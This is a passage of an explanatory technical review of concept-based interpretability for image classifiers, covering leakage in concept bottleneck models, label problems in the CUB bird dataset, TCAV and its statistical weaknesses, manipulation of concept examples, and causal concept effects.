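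The label predictor may also be too simple to make full use of the concepts. Suppose a label is positive when exactly one of two concepts is present, and all four combinations are equally common. The concepts determine the label, but a linear predictor can get at most three of the four combinations right, an accuracy of 75%. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) changed the labels of three synthetic datasets in a similar way. The accuracy of a linear predictor given the true concepts fell from 100% to 69%, 81% and 86%.

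### Leakage through soft scores

Leakage is label information in a model's concept scores beyond what the true concepts contain. AUC can miss it completely. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, numbered 0 to 9, and a concept is present only in classes 5 to 9. A model gives every picture from class k the score

s_k = (k + 0.5) / 10,

so the scores run from 0.05 for class 0 to 0.95 for class 9. Every positive scores above 0.5 and every negative below it, so both concept accuracy and AUC are perfect. But the score also identifies the class exactly, whereas the true concept allows only 20% accuracy. Even a linear label predictor can take advantage of this. If it gives class k the value 2s_k·s − s_k² for a score of s, the class whose s_k is closest to s always wins.

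The AUC does not detect the leak because it compares positives only with negatives. Scores within each group can vary without changing the AUC, and training on the label encourages the model to use that variation to predict the label.

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by how much more each learned score reveals about the label than the true concept does. For a learned score ĉ_i, its true concept c_i and the label y, the concept-to-label leakage is

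CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i, y) − I(c_i, y)] / H(y)).

H is uncertainty and I is mutual information, both in bits. In the example, H(y) is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. The true concept provides 1 bit about y and the learned score provides all 3.32, so the leakage is (3.32 − 1)/3.32 = 0.70. A model's overall leakage is the average over its concepts.

The formula compares how much information there is, not what the information is about. In the same example, a yes-or-no score that separated odd classes from even ones would also provide exactly 1 bit, so its leakage would be 0 even though it is only weakly related to the concept. Its low concept AUC of 0.6 would reveal this. The formula is also applied to one score at a time, so it can miss label information that appears only in a combination of scores.

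Models with the same concept AUC and task accuracy can still differ in leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models with soft scores on synthetic pictures of 3D shapes, giving the concepts ten times as much weight in one as in the other. Both models had a concept AUC and a task accuracy of 1.000. When the researchers replaced the scores with the correct concept values, the task accuracy of the model with the higher concept weight stayed at 100%, but the other's fell to about 33%. Its label predictor had learned to use details of the scores that the correct values don't contain. Across six datasets, the leakage measure's correlation with this kind of drop in accuracy ranged from 0.54 to 0.84.

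Giving the concepts more weight in training reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. Leaving out concepts generally increased it. Parisini and colleagues removed about a third of the concepts from each of three datasets, which lowered the task accuracy achievable from the true values of the remaining concepts from 100% to 79%, 75% and 66%. Leakage rose in eight of the nine comparisons, three per dataset at different levels of concept training. When a concept needed for the task is missing, training strongly favors encoding the missing information in the scores of the other concepts.

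The results on PartImageNet fit this pattern. Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage in hard models on any dataset. Soft models leaked more, especially on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, where many classes share parts. Leakage on PartImageNet also fell as the concepts were given more weight.

### Accurate scores from the wrong evidence

A concept score can be accurate and show no leakage by this measure, yet still come from the wrong part of the picture. For example, a model could output "quadruped tail" whenever it recognises a dog, and usually be right. Alshami and colleagues checked for this with attribution maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a concept score. They calculated the share of the positive contributions that fell inside the labelled part. Across three ways of making the maps, the models' average shares were 11% to 23% on PartImageNet and 5% to 10%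 on Pascal-Part.

These shares are very low partly because many of the parts are tiny. A map spread evenly over the picture would score the share of the picture that the part covers, which averages about 7% on PartImageNet and 5% on Pascal-Part. The PartImageNet models did somewhat better than that, while some of the Pascal-Part results were no better. The three kinds of map often ranked the models differently, so they are better evidence that localisation is weak in general than of which model is best.

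Alshami and colleagues tested models without relying on attribution maps, using pictures of synthetic birds in which one attribute was swapped for another, such as a different wing colour. Models trained on CUB detected the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, and correctly reported the old one as absent 50% to 61% of the time. All but one of these models had a concept accuracy of 95% or 96% on ordinary bird photographs. The models probably missed so many of the changes because they had memorised which attributes go with each species.

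### Where accuracy on birds comes from

CUB has strongly influenced research into bottleneck models. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 used it. The dataset contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and one person labelled each photograph for 312 attributes, such as a curved beak. The usual version, which Koh and colleagues prepared, keeps 112 of these attributes and gives every photograph of a species the majority label for that species, whatever the photograph shows.

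Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that these class-level labels agree with the original image-level ones for about 82% of photograph–concept pairs. Limiting the comparison to the annotators' most confident answers raised agreement only to 84%. The labels can disagree because the photograph hides a feature of the species, such as the colour of its legs, or because the vote erases differences within a species, such as those between males and females.

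Standard models match the class-level labels about 95% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a detector relying on the visible evidence would match them only about 82% of the time, as the annotators did, so a much higher score means the detector is using clues to the species. But some of the annotators' 18% disagreement with the class-level labels comes from their own mistakes, so an ideal detector might match those labels somewhat more often.

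Class-level labels also put no useful limit on task accuracy. Each species has its own combination of concepts, so a lookup table could identify the species from the labels with 100% accuracy. A model that recognises the species can also predict every concept label correctly without detecting any of the concepts in the image. This explains how hard models can reach 72–73% on CUB with almost no measured leakage. Their concept scores contain no more label information than the class-level labels do, but those labels already identify the species.

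Saralajew and colleagues trained three kinds of label predictor on the image-level labels to test how well the visible concepts predict the species. The best one, a small neural network, was correct 37.5% of the time. Common bottleneck models reach 70% or more.

This 37.5% is a reference point, not a strict limit like the one for true concepts. It relies on one person's yes-or-no answers, which contain errors and omit differences of degree, such as how curved a beak is. A detector trained on thousands of photographs can average out some of those errors, and its soft scores can legitimately reflect such differences. The gap between 37.5% and 70% is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove leakage.

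Saralajew and colleagues then tried to find the source of the extra accuracy. They compared a standard bottleneck model with a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector as well as a score and predicts the label from the vectors. A third model could use only small patches of the photograph to score each concept, and had no trained label predictor of its own. They trained new linear label predictors on each model's concept scores, and again after converting the scores to yes-or-no values.

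| Labels | Model | Concept AUC | Model's own accuracy | Accuracy from concept scores | Accuracy from yes-or-no values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-level | CEM | 0.67 | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Image-level | Standard | 0.64 | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Image-level | Local patches | 0.70 | – | 25.2% | 21.8% |
| Class-level | CEM | 0.90 | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Class-level | Standard | 0.89 | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
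| Class-level | Local patches | 0.83 | – | 42.8% | 46.0% |

With image-level labels, the local model had the highest concept AUC and by far the lowest task accuracy, so the two measures would lead to different choices of model. The AUCs of 0.64 to 0.70 are low partly because errors in the test labels reduce the AUC of even a good detector.

The CEM's own accuracy was 15 points higher than the accuracy from its scores, and most of this gap must come from information in its vectors that is missing from its scores. A new label predictor trained on those vectors reached 68.6%, about the same as the model itself. For the standard model, the gap was only 1 point, but the accuracy from its scores was still 57%, well above the 37.5% reference. Any extra information about the species was therefore in the scores.

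To find out how the model reaches its result, Saralajew and colleagues varied how much of the photograph each concept detector could use. They trained these models on class-level labels and kept the rest of the design the same.

| Area visible to each detector | Concept AUC | Accuracy from concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 0.93 | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 0.83 | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 0.80 | 32% |
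| 9 × 9 pixels | 0.74 | 16% |

The drop from 72% to 43% suggests that much of the species information in the scores came from outside the immediate area of each concept. Leakage can't explain the whole drop, because the detectors also got worse at detecting their concepts. A small patch may not contain a whole wing pattern, and changing the network to use only small patches may also affect its other abilities.

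Training on the species made one model's concept scores better for identifying birds but worse for detecting the concepts they were named after. When Saralajew and colleagues trained the 33-pixel model on species and concepts together, the accuracy of species predictions from its concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, but its concept AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.72.

Task accuracy can also fall sharply while concept accuracy barely changes. A standard model represents the picture and the concept as vectors, and calculates a concept score from their lengths and the angle between them. In a separate experiment, Saralajew and colleagues fixed both lengths so that only the angle could vary. Concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%, but task accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. The lengths seem to have carried information about the species, although restricting the scores to a narrow range could also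 have made the label predictor harder to train.

The researchers also blurred the part of the bird that each concept refers to. In the local model trained on class-level labels, the concept's score fell by an average of 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1, which was 0.36 more than when they blurred a random area. The CEM's scores fell by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, 0.02 more than for a random area. Yet the blurring changed the CEM's species prediction in 19% of cases, so its concept scores barely reflected evidence that affected its predictions.

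Even the local model, which limits each detector to a small patch, often used the wrong part. Blurring the relevant part lowered its scores for head concepts by 0.76, but those for other concepts by only 0.14. Its strongest evidence was close to the right place 80% of the time for head concepts, but only 18% of the time for body concepts. Class-level labels are the same for every photograph of a species, so the model can predict them all from the head, which is especially useful for identifying species. Training on image-level labels changed the accuracy of location to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

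### Concepts labelled by other models

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so some bottleneck models learn them from a vision-language model instead. Debole and colleagues compared four such models with a standard one trained on human concept labels. They measured task performance by F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1.

Models could predict labels well without producing scores that matched the human concepts. When predicting the label "gender" from photographs of celebrities, the standard model had an F1 of 0.95 and a mean concept AUC of 0.75. The other four models had F1 scores of 0.95 to 0.99, but concept AUCs of only 0.32 to 0.51. On birds, the standard model had an F1 of 0.69 and a concept AUC of 0.91, while another model had an F1 of 0.68 and a concept AUC of 0.25.

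A score that ranks examples backwards can still be informative, because a linear label predictor can reverse it with a negative weight. But the low AUCs show that a person who took the scores at face value would often be misled.

Across 75 trained models, Debole and colleagues found that concept AUC had a rank correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement, which measures how far each score depends on only one concept, and −0.76 with a measure of unwanted links between concepts. By contrast, they found no strong relationship between label performance and concept quality. The concept AUC results complicate the statement in their abstract that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated.

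Label performance correlated with leakage at 0.64, and at 0.97 on the bird dataset alone. Unlike Parisini and colleagues, Debole and colleagues measure leakage as the average improvement in label predictions when a predictor uses the learned concepts instead of the true ones. They acknowledge that a model with poor label predictions tends to get a low score on this measure. Part of the correlation therefore comes from how they measure leakage.

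Skirzyński and colleagues tested for leakage more directly, using computer-generated pictures of robots. The task was to sort the robots into two types, and the researchers knew the exact rule linking body parts to types. They trained "label-free" bottleneck models, which learn without human concept labels, on three sets of concepts that other AI models had chosen or labelled. Replacing the models' uncertain concept values with the true ones should have helped, but it lowered accuracy on all three sets, for example from 73% to 64% on the set written by a language model.

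The researchers then replaced each uncertain score with the model's own yes-or-no prediction. This did not change the prediction for any concept, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The label predictor must have been using details of the soft scores that both replacements removed. Skirzyński and colleagues saw the same drop on two real datasets.

### When leakage is useful

Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga argues in a 2026 paper, cited by Saralajew and colleagues, that when the concept set is incomplete, a model may need some leakage to be accurate and to respond well to corrections, though the leakage must be properly localised. Saralajew and colleagues accept the general argument and regard CUB as an incomplete concept set, but they object to crediting the concepts with accuracy before anyone has checked where it comes from.

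The robot experiments provide some support for Espinosa Zarlenga's view. In one, Skirzyński and colleagues trained models on pictures with only six of the ten types of foot. The concept list named those six types but had no general concept for pointy or flat feet, which the rule used. In the test set, 40% of the robots had one of the other four types.

| Model | Accuracy before corrections | Accuracy after corrections |
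|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 78% | 86% |
| CEM | 86% | 88% |
| Ordinary network | 88% | – |

The CEM, which can pass extra information from the picture to its label predictor, was more accurate than the standard model both before and after simulated human corrections, which used the true concept values. Corrections could not add a concept that was missing from the list, and even with every listed concept corrected, the standard model was right on only 77% of robots with unfamiliar feet, compared with 92% of the rest.

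The extra information was not always usable, though. A probe trained on the CEM's vectors for robots with unfamiliar feet could tell whether the feet were pointy or flat with 99% accuracy. When the probe was trained on robots with familiar feet instead, its accuracy on the unfamiliar ones ranged from 30% to 90%. The CEM's label predictor had also learned only from familiar feet, so it could not reliably use the information about foot shape in the vectors.

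## Measuring how the output responds to a concept's direction

Concept AUC can't show whether the layers after the probe use the concept. TCAV, by Kim and colleagues, tests those layers by measuring how a class score responds to small steps along the CAV.

### From a gradient to a score

1. Train a CAV, v, for "striped" with random pictures as the negatives, and scale it to length 1.
2. Run a picture of a zebra through the network as far as the chosen layer.
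3. Calculate the gradient of the zebra score at that layer. The gradient lists how fast the score rises as each activation increases.
4. Multiply the gradient and the CAV entry by entry and add up the results.
5. Do the same for every zebra picture, and count how often the total is positive.

The total in step 4 is a directional derivative, the rate at which the score for class k changes as the activations move in the concept's direction:

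S(x) = ∇g_k(h(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S(x) is above zero. Suppose the layer has three activations, the gradient for one zebra is (0.2, −0.5, 1.0) and the CAV is (0.6, 0, 0.8). Then

S = 0.2 × 0.6 + (−0.5) × 0 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.92,

so a step of 0.1 along the CAV would raise the zebra score by about 0.092. If the derivative is positive for four zebras out of five, the TCAV score is 0.8.

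The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each derivative, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect. The score is 1 whether the derivative for every zebra image is 0.001 or 10. The score can also be high when the average effect is negative. For example, derivatives of 0.92, 0.40, 0.15, 0.05 and −2.00 give a score of 0.8, but their mean is −0.10. A score of 0 can mean that every derivative is negative or that every derivative is exactly zero, as Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV*.

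Averaging the derivatives keeps their size, but the result depends on the units of the activations. Multiplying the derivative by the distance the concept usually moves the activations gives a more useful number. If striped pictures lie on average 2 units further along the CAV than other pictures, a derivative of 0.92 predicts a change of 1.84 in the zebra score, provided the slope stays constant over that distance.

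The class score in these formulas is usually the logit, the raw number that the network converts into a probability by comparing it with the other classes' logits. A step towards "striped" might raise the zebra logit by 0.92 and the tiger logit by 1.5. The TCAV score for zebra would count this as a positive influence, even though the step makes "zebra" less likely relative to "tiger".

### Checking the score against chance

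Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with the same concept pictures but a new set of random pictures each time. This gives 500 TCAV scores. A two-sided t-test then checks whether their mean differs from 0.5, the value they expect if the concept has no consistent influence:

t = (mean − 0.5) / (s / √R),

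where s is the standard deviation of the scores and R is the number of runs. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. With their two hypotheses, a threshold of 0.05 would become 0.025. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, the concept "dotted" had high scores for zebras, and this test rejected them.

Later studies often use fewer runs. *E-TCAV* (2026) describes tests with 30 CAVs per concept and a threshold of 0.05. Nicolson and colleagues also trained 30, but used a threshold of 0.01. They compared the scores of these CAVs with those of CAVs trained to separate one random set from another.

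The number of runs affects which results count as significant. If the scores have a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.15, t is 2.98 with 500 runs and 0.73 with 30. Only the first result passes the corrected test, although the concept's apparent influence is equally slight in both.

A more serious weakness is that all the runs share the same concept pictures. Suppose a tester picks 30 random pictures, calls them a concept and compares them with 500 other random sets of 30, one per run. Suppose also that the CAV is the difference of means and the gradient is the same for every zebra. Each run then scores 1 if the "concept" pictures lie further along the gradient on average than that run's random pictures, and 0 otherwise. The share of runs that score 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so it is usually far from one half. At a threshold of 0.025, the test would find this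 meaningless concept significant about 90% of the time with 500 runs and 58% with 30.

Gradients in real networks vary from picture to picture, so these rates are only a rough guide. But the calculation shows that the test checks only whether the result depends on the choice of random pictures. To check whether it also depends on the choice of concept pictures, the tester can create many fake concepts, each with its own fixed set of random pictures, and see whether the mean score for "striped" falls outside the range of the fake concepts' mean scores.

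### Why more random pictures may not steady the score

The TCAV score can vary between runs even when the CAV hardly does. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved under mild conditions that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The variance of each directional derivative falls at the same rate. Their experiments on images, tables, text and combined image–text models showed the same pattern. But in most settings, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as N grew.

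They attribute this to pictures whose derivative is close to zero. A tiny change in the CAV can flip the derivative's sign, and each flip changes the count by one picture. If the true derivative is exactly zero, a better estimate of the CAV does not help, because the sign is still random. A tester might get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and draw different conclusions.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the available random pictures among several modest-sized runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. For uses that need a stable direction, such as editing activations, they recommend using one large set of random pictures and computing the direction as the difference of means.

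Schnoor and colleagues argue against splitting the pictures, because each CAV then has fewer examples and more noise. They train one CAV on all the pictures and replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one:

contribution of picture x = Φ(S(x) / τ(x))

Here τ(x) is the standard error of the derivative due to uncertainty in the CAV, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A derivative of zero contributes 0.5, and one that is two standard errors above zero contributes 0.98. The experiments compared several versions on bird photographs, using ten attributes, ten species and a ResNet-18 with fixed features. A version with a gentler curve closely matched the average of five separate runs and varied less, while the standard score varied most. The ranking of concepts barely changed.

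This smoother score doesn't measure effect size either. A derivative of 0.001 with a standard error of 0.0001 still contributes almost 1. Smoothing also can't correct a CAV that represents the wrong thing. When Schnoor and colleagues estimated directions from comparisons within each species instead of from all birds together, the share of pictures with positive derivatives sometimes changed considerably. The ordinary CAVs probably encoded some information about species.

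### Comparing one concept with another

The CAVs of related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often similar. To separate them, Kim and colleagues train relative CAVs, using examples of other concepts as negatives instead of random pictures. For stripes, the negatives are a mixture of dotted and meshed textures. The resulting direction mostly excludes what the textures share and represents how striped textures differ from the others.

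"Striped" can get a high relative score even if the network does not respond to stripes. Suppose adding stripes to a plain picture leaves the zebra score unchanged, while adding dots lowers it by 0.5. Moving from dots to stripes then raises the score by 0.5, but only because the dots are removed. Testing each concept against random pictures as well can reveal this.

Kim and colleagues also used CAVs to sort pictures, which helps show what a direction represents. They trained a CAV for "CEO" and ranked pictures of stripes by how closely their activations matched it. The top three were pinstripes, probably because of their link with suits and ties. If a "ruler" CAV ranks mostly large, dark lesions at the top, a tester should doubt the label before calculating any TCAV scores.

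### Captions, saliency maps and eye disease

Kim and colleagues first applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used image-recognition networks. Red scored as important for the class "fire engine", stripes for "zebra" and Siberian huskies for "dogsled". The concept "female" scored as highly relevant to "apron", although neither network had gender as a label. "Arms" scored as more important for "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. These results are plausible, but nobody knew the correct answers in advance.

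They therefore built a dataset in which they could estimate the answers. It had three classes (zebra, cab and cucumber), and each picture had a one-word caption written on it. In one version, the caption always matched the class. In others, the researchers replaced it with a random word in a set share of the pictures, such as 30%. They trained four networks on versions with different shares of random captions. Each network could learn to classify the pictures by the object, the caption or both.

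To estimate whether a network used the object or the caption, the researchers tested it on pictures without captions. If it stayed accurate, they concluded that it relied on the object. For each class, they then trained one CAV on the pictures and another on the captions, with all the other pixels shuffled. For cabs, all four networks did well without captions, and the TCAV score was higher for the object than for the caption. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the object.

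This is good evidence that TCAV can track a large change in what a network uses, but the comparison covers only a few networks and two simple concepts. Accuracy without captions is also an imperfect measure of how much a network relies on them, because a network that can use either the object or the caption would stay accurate when the caption is missing, even if the caption influences its output when present.

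The researchers also asked 50 people to judge the same networks from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output. Each person looked at maps for one network and rated how important the object and the caption were to it. People were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The experiment shows that people misread these saliency maps, but it doesn't show that they would do better with TCAV, because nobody judged the networks from TCAV scores.

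Kim and colleagues tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For level 4, TCAV scores were high for signs that doctors associate with that level and low for an unrelated sign. For level 1, scores were fairly high for a type of aneurysm that is more typical of level 2. The network often graded level 1 images as level 2, and its sensitivity to these aneurysms may explain why. The doctor they consulted said she would want to reduce the weight the network gives this sign at level 1. Changing the aneurysms in the images and checking whether the grade changes would test that explanation more directly.

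### When layers disagree

Nicolson and colleagues created a dataset called Elements to study TCAV on a task whose rules they knew. Each picture contains four objects that vary in colour, shape and texture, and the classes are combinations such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares". A network can classify nearly every picture correctly only if it uses these properties correctly. Their standard network reached 99.98% accuracy on new pictures.

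TCAV gave contradictory results for some concepts. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next. Inaccurate probes can't explain this, because the shape probes were over 93% accurate at every layer the researchers used. The researchers found a similar problem in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Probes for "striped" were over 96% accurate at every layer tested, but TCAV showed stripes raising the scores for "tiger" and "leopard" only near the end of the network.

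To measure how common such disagreements are, they calculated a consistency score for each pair of concept and class:

consistency = |2p − 1|,

where p is the share of layers at which the TCAV score is above the average for random CAVs. They counted only layers with significant scores. If three of four layers are above the average, the consistency is 0.5. If two are above and two below, it is 0.

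| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Share of pairs at 0.5 or below | 23% | 14% |
| Share of pairs at exactly 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

If the results at four layers were independent coin tosses, the mean consistency would be 0.375. Layers therefore agree much more often than by chance, but a tester who uses a single layer still risks picking one that contradicts the others. In the melanoma network, for example, the "ruler" score was above the random average at one layer and below it at another, although the probes' accuracies differed by less than 1%.

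Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, and consider the result inconclusive if the layers give conflicting results. They suspect that each layer represents a different aspect of the concept. *GCAV* (2025) instead combines the CAVs from all layers into one representation, which makes the results more consistent. But if the layers represent different aspects of "striped", combining them may hide a conflict that the tester should know about.

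TCAV also fails at layers followed only by linear steps. The gradient at such a layer is the same for every picture, so the derivative along a CAV is too, and the TCAV score for that CAV can only be 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues therefore left out the final convolutional layer of both networks.

### Red triangles

When a CAV picks up properties that accompany the concept, the TCAV score also includes their influence. Rane and colleagues name this and instability as two main problems with CAV-based scores.

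Nicolson and colleagues demonstrated this by training networks on three versions of the Elements dataset. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, triangles could be any colour, but only triangles could be red. In the third, all triangles were red and all red objects were triangles. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more similar as the association between the two concepts grew stronger. In the third version, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

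Nicolson and colleagues then calculated TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which has nothing to do with colour. In the version with no association, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores at several layers. In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" also had a high score. Nearly half of the 5,000 test pictures (2,374) contained a striped triangle, and the network recognised all of them, so they think it is unlikely that the network used colour. They suggest instead that the "red" CAV pointed partly towards "triangle", and that the network responded to that part.

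A network with perfect accuracy can't require triangles to be red, because it would miss the blue and green ones, but it could still raise the score slightly for red objects. In this version red is a reliable sign of a triangle, so the increase need not cause any mistakes and training would not penalize it. Changing the colour of the striped triangles and comparing the network's scores would show whether red raises the score.

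Properties that exclude each other cause the opposite problem. Nicolson and colleagues often found negative similarity between the CAVs for different colours, so the "red" direction also meant "not blue" and "not green". A network that uses blue to recognise blue squares could then have a low "red" score for that class, even if the amount of red made no difference.

They recommend calculating the cosine similarity between the CAVs of related concepts and checking that it makes sense. They also caution that a high TCAV score may be due to an associated concept.

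### Where the concept appears

As with "dark borders" in the melanoma network, a CAV may represent a concept mainly in one part of the picture. In a convolutional layer, the activations form a grid, with several numbers at each position. The CAV has the same shape, so a tester can calculate its length at each position (i, j):

n_ij = √(v_ij1² + v_ij2² + … + v_ijD²),

where D is the number of values per position. Nicolson and colleagues call these lengths spatial norms. If the norm is close to zero in one corner, activations there add almost nothing to the directional derivative, whatever the network does with them.

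In another experiment, a network learned classes that depended on position, such as "striped triangles on the left". Separate CAVs were then trained for stripes on the left and stripes on the right. The left-hand CAV scored highly for this class, but the right-hand CAV often scored no differently from random CAVs. An ordinary "striped" CAV also scored highly, but its score alone could not show that position mattered.

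They recommend plotting the spatial norms to check that a CAV covers the expected part of the picture. Position-specific CAVs can also be useful. For example, an auditor would want to know if a skin classifier responded to a ruler at the bottom of a photograph but not at the top, because clinics may place rulers differently.

### Tampering with the concept examples

Slight changes to the small set of pictures that defines a concept can also change TCAV results, even when the network stays the same. Brown and Kvinge (2021) showed this in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*. They changed each pixel value in 40 pictures of stripes by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, choosing changes that moved the pictures' activations towards the average for 1,000 unrelated pictures.

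A CAV trained on the altered pictures no longer represented stripes well. Brown and Kvinge measured the average size of the derivatives instead of the share that were positive. Across four layers of the InceptionV1 network, the average for "striped" and "zebra" ranged from 0.66 to 0.90 with the original pictures and from 0.17 to 0.44 with the altered ones. They repeated each calculation with 70 sets of random pictures as negatives, so an unlucky choice can't explain the drop.

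The same method can make an irrelevant concept look important. Brown and Kvinge altered pictures of corgis so that their activations resembled those of honeycomb textures. TCAV then indicated that "corgi" was important for recognising honeycombs. Pictures altered using InceptionV1 also produced misleading TCAV results on two networks with different designs, at all but one of the layers tested. An attacker may therefore not need access to the network under audit.

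Random noise had a smaller and less regular effect. Adding it to the striped pictures lowered the average derivative from 0.90 to 0.62 at one layer, but by no more than 0.08 at the other three. Blurry or heavily compressed pictures might therefore affect a result by accident.

An attacker could also manipulate the CAV by changing the negative examples, which strongly affect its direction. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) manipulated a CAV directly in a ResNet-18 and pushed the derivatives for three classes towards signs they had chosen in advance.

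These attacks matter most when many auditors share one collection of concept pictures, or when the company under audit supplies the pictures. Testing the probe on pictures from an independent source would probably expose the attack on stripes, because a probe trained on the altered pictures should do poorly on unaltered ones. The auditor should also choose the negatives before seeing any TCAV scores.

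### Small steps and full changes

A directional derivative describes the effect of a very small step, so it can miss the effect of adding a whole ruler, as in the earlier example of a sudden jump. It can also give the wrong size or sign for that effect. Let r be the amount of "ruler" in the activations, from 0 (none) to 1 (a typical ruler). The table shows four ways r could contribute to a cancer score.

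| Contribution to the score | Slope without a ruler (r = 0) | Slope with a ruler (r = 1) | Effect of adding the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2r | 2 | 2 | +2 |
| 4 × min(r, 0.5) | 4 | 0 | +2 |
| 4 × max(0, r − 0.5) | 0 | 4 | +2 |
| 2r − 3r² | 2 | −4 | −1 |

The ruler raises the cancer score by 2 in each of the first three rows, but the slopes range from 0 to 4. In the second row, the ruler's contribution levels off halfway, so if all the photographs in the test contain a ruler, every derivative is zero and the TCAV score is 0, although removing the ruler would lower the cancer score by 2. In the third row, the derivative is zero for photographs without a ruler, although adding one would raise the cancer score by 2. In the last row, a small step from r = 0 raises the cancer score, but adding the whole ruler lowers it.

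Levelling off is a particular concern for TCAV because it uses pictures of the class being tested, which often contain the concept already. Almost every zebra picture has stripes, so the derivative measures whether slightly more stripes would raise the score. A comparison with a zebra that has no stripes would be more interesting.

*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) proposes taking a fixed-size step along the CAV and rerunning the later layers. This captures nonlinear changes in the network's response that a derivative misses, but the result can depend on the length of the step. In the second row of the table, a step from r = 0 to r = 0.25 raises the score by 1, and a step from r = 0 to r = 1 raises it by 2.

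A step can also point in the wrong direction, whatever its size. In the earlier example with brightness, a ruler raised activation r and left activation u unchanged, but the best classifier subtracted u to cancel the brightness. Scaled to length 1, its weights for r and u were about (0.74, −0.67). Suppose the cancer score is −u, so the network doesn't use r. The derivative along the classifier's direction is then 0.67 for every photograph, and TCAV gives "ruler" the maximum score of 1. The derivative along the difference of means, (1, 0), is zero, which is correct.

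## Removing or changing the concept and watching the output

TCAV can give "ruler" its maximum score in a network that ignores rulers, because the result depends on a fitted direction. Editing the photograph avoids that problem. The tester removes only the ruler, runs the network again and records how much the cancer score changes.

### Editing the input

The average of these changes over many photographs is the causal concept effect, or CaCE. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined it as

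CaCE = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)],

where f(x) is the network's output and do(C = 1) means that someone sets the concept to "present" without changing any other concept. Merely comparing photographs that already have a ruler with photographs that don't can give a very different number. Suppose a classifier diagnoses every lesion correctly and ignores rulers, and 90% of the photographs with a ruler show melanomas, compared with 10% of those without. Its average output is 0.9 with a ruler and 0.1 without, an observed difference of 0.8. The causal effect is 0.

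Goyal and colleagues tested this with networks that classified pictures of a single bar as horizontal or vertical. The bar was red or green, and the researchers could recolour it without changing anything else. They trained the networks on datasets with different links between colour and orientation.

| Share of red among horizontal / vertical bars | Causal effect of colour | Observed difference | TCAV score |
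|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

The observed difference is close to what a perfect classifier that ignored colour would produce, for example 0.96 in the second row, so it reflects the data more than the network. In another dataset, where 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red, the causal effect was still zero but the TCAV score was 1.0. This is an error because the network received the maximum score for a concept it did not use. A score of 0.96 beside an effect of 0.47 is not an error in itself, because TCAV counts only signs.

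A causal effect of zero can also hide reliance on the concept, because positive and negative effects cancel. If a ruler raises the cancer score by 0.4 for half of the lesions and lowers it by 0.4 for the other half, CaCE is 0, although the network relies on the ruler every time. The tester should also report the spread of the individual changes or their average absolute size.

The result also depends on which output the tester measures. Version A of the small skin classifier reports cancer when its score, 3a + 2r − 2, is above zero, where a is the irregularity of the border and r is 1 if there is a ruler and 0 if not. The ruler always adds 2 to the score. But if a is above 0.67 for every lesion in the auditing dataset, the verdict is "cancer" with or without a ruler, so the effect on the verdict is zero.

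Recolouring a bar is easy, but removing a ruler means filling in the skin behind it, and the network may respond to the filled-in patch. A sensible control is to remove something irrelevant of the same size and measure how much the output changes then too. Some concepts can't be changed alone even in principle. Goyal and colleagues note that their definition may fail for concepts that exclude each other, since making a ruler black also makes it not white.

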